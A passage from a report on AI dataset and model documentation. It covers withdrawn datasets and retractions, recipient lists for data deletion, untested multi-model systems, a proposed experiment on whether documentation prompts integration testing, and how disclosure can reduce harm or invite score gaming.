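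Barnett also warned Kaggle about a separate collection of face pictures that researchers had used to train models to detect strokes. It included pictures of celebrities and of people with Bell's palsy, a different condition that also makes the face droop. Kaggle left it online until a dental journal complained that some of the pictures infringed its copyright. The page now shows only an error message, so a researcher who already has a copy would not learn from it why the collection was removed.

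Journals have had more effect than warnings to individual readers. By July, they had retracted seven articles based on the stroke and diabetes data. A retraction comes late, but other researchers can see it, and it gives them a personal reason to check where their data came from.

Some dataset creators now try to keep in touch with their readers. *BabelFake* (2026) describes a collection of genuine and manipulated videos that only approved academic researchers may use. Its creators plan to keep a list of recipients. If a person in the videos withdraws, the creators will notify everyone on the list, who will then have to delete that person's data. By contrast, anyone can download the robot-training videos described in *HABIT* (2026). Its creators promise to remove a participant's recordings from their own sites within 14 business days, but they warn participants in the consent form that nobody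 can recall copies other people already have.

A list of recipients makes a warning much more likely to reach them. It doesn't guarantee that they will delete anything, and it excludes people without a university post, who may have good reasons to examine the data. It would also help researchers study how readers respond, because the creators could ask everyone on the list what they did after a warning.

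### Builders who combine several models

None of these studies tested people who build a system from several documented models. Boyd's participants had one dataset, Liang and colleagues changed the cards of individual models, and Erlei and colleagues let people hand each question to one system. Their results may not apply to the shop's supplier, who has five models to combine.

The supplier's engineer would have at least five documents to read, while three of Boyd's participants were put off at first by a single datasheet. The most important fact may also be missing from all of the documents. The shop could not have learned from any component card that its safety classifier would miss 20% of the large model's harmful replies, so the engineer's best response to the cards would be to test the two models together.

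An experiment could check whether documentation leads builders to test their models together. Researchers could give 80 engineers the same language models and classifier and ask each of them to build an assistant for a shop. All of them would get the component cards, and half would also get one page on what happens when the models work together. The researchers would record who tested the combination before declaring the assistant finished. They would then send every assistant the same set of difficult requests and count the harmful replies and the harmless replies that the classifier blocked. Comparing the two groups would show whether the extra page changed how the engineers built their assistants, and the counts would give a rough idea of the harm that customers would have suffered.

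### Harm to the people affected

No study described here measured the fifth outcome, less harm to real people. The closest evidence comes from other products. In their review of earlier research, Erlei and colleagues report that prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and led customers to prefer restaurants with better grades. Mandatory nutrition labels also changed what people bought.

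These are reasons to think disclosure can reduce harm, but a hygiene grade has several advantages over a datasheet. An outside inspector assigns it, and customers can understand it in a second and see it when choosing where to eat. A dataset's creators write their own datasheet, and the people the finished system affects will probably never see it. The customer in Leeds who gets advice about American refund law depends on the supplier's engineer having read the warning.

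Publishing results can also lead people to improve their scores without improving what the scores measure. When health authorities published report cards on the quality of care, some providers became more selective about which patients they treated, because very sick patients would lower their scores. AI developers could do something similar. If a model card has to include error rates for older customers, a developer with a high error rate could choose an easier set of older customers for the next test instead of improving the model.
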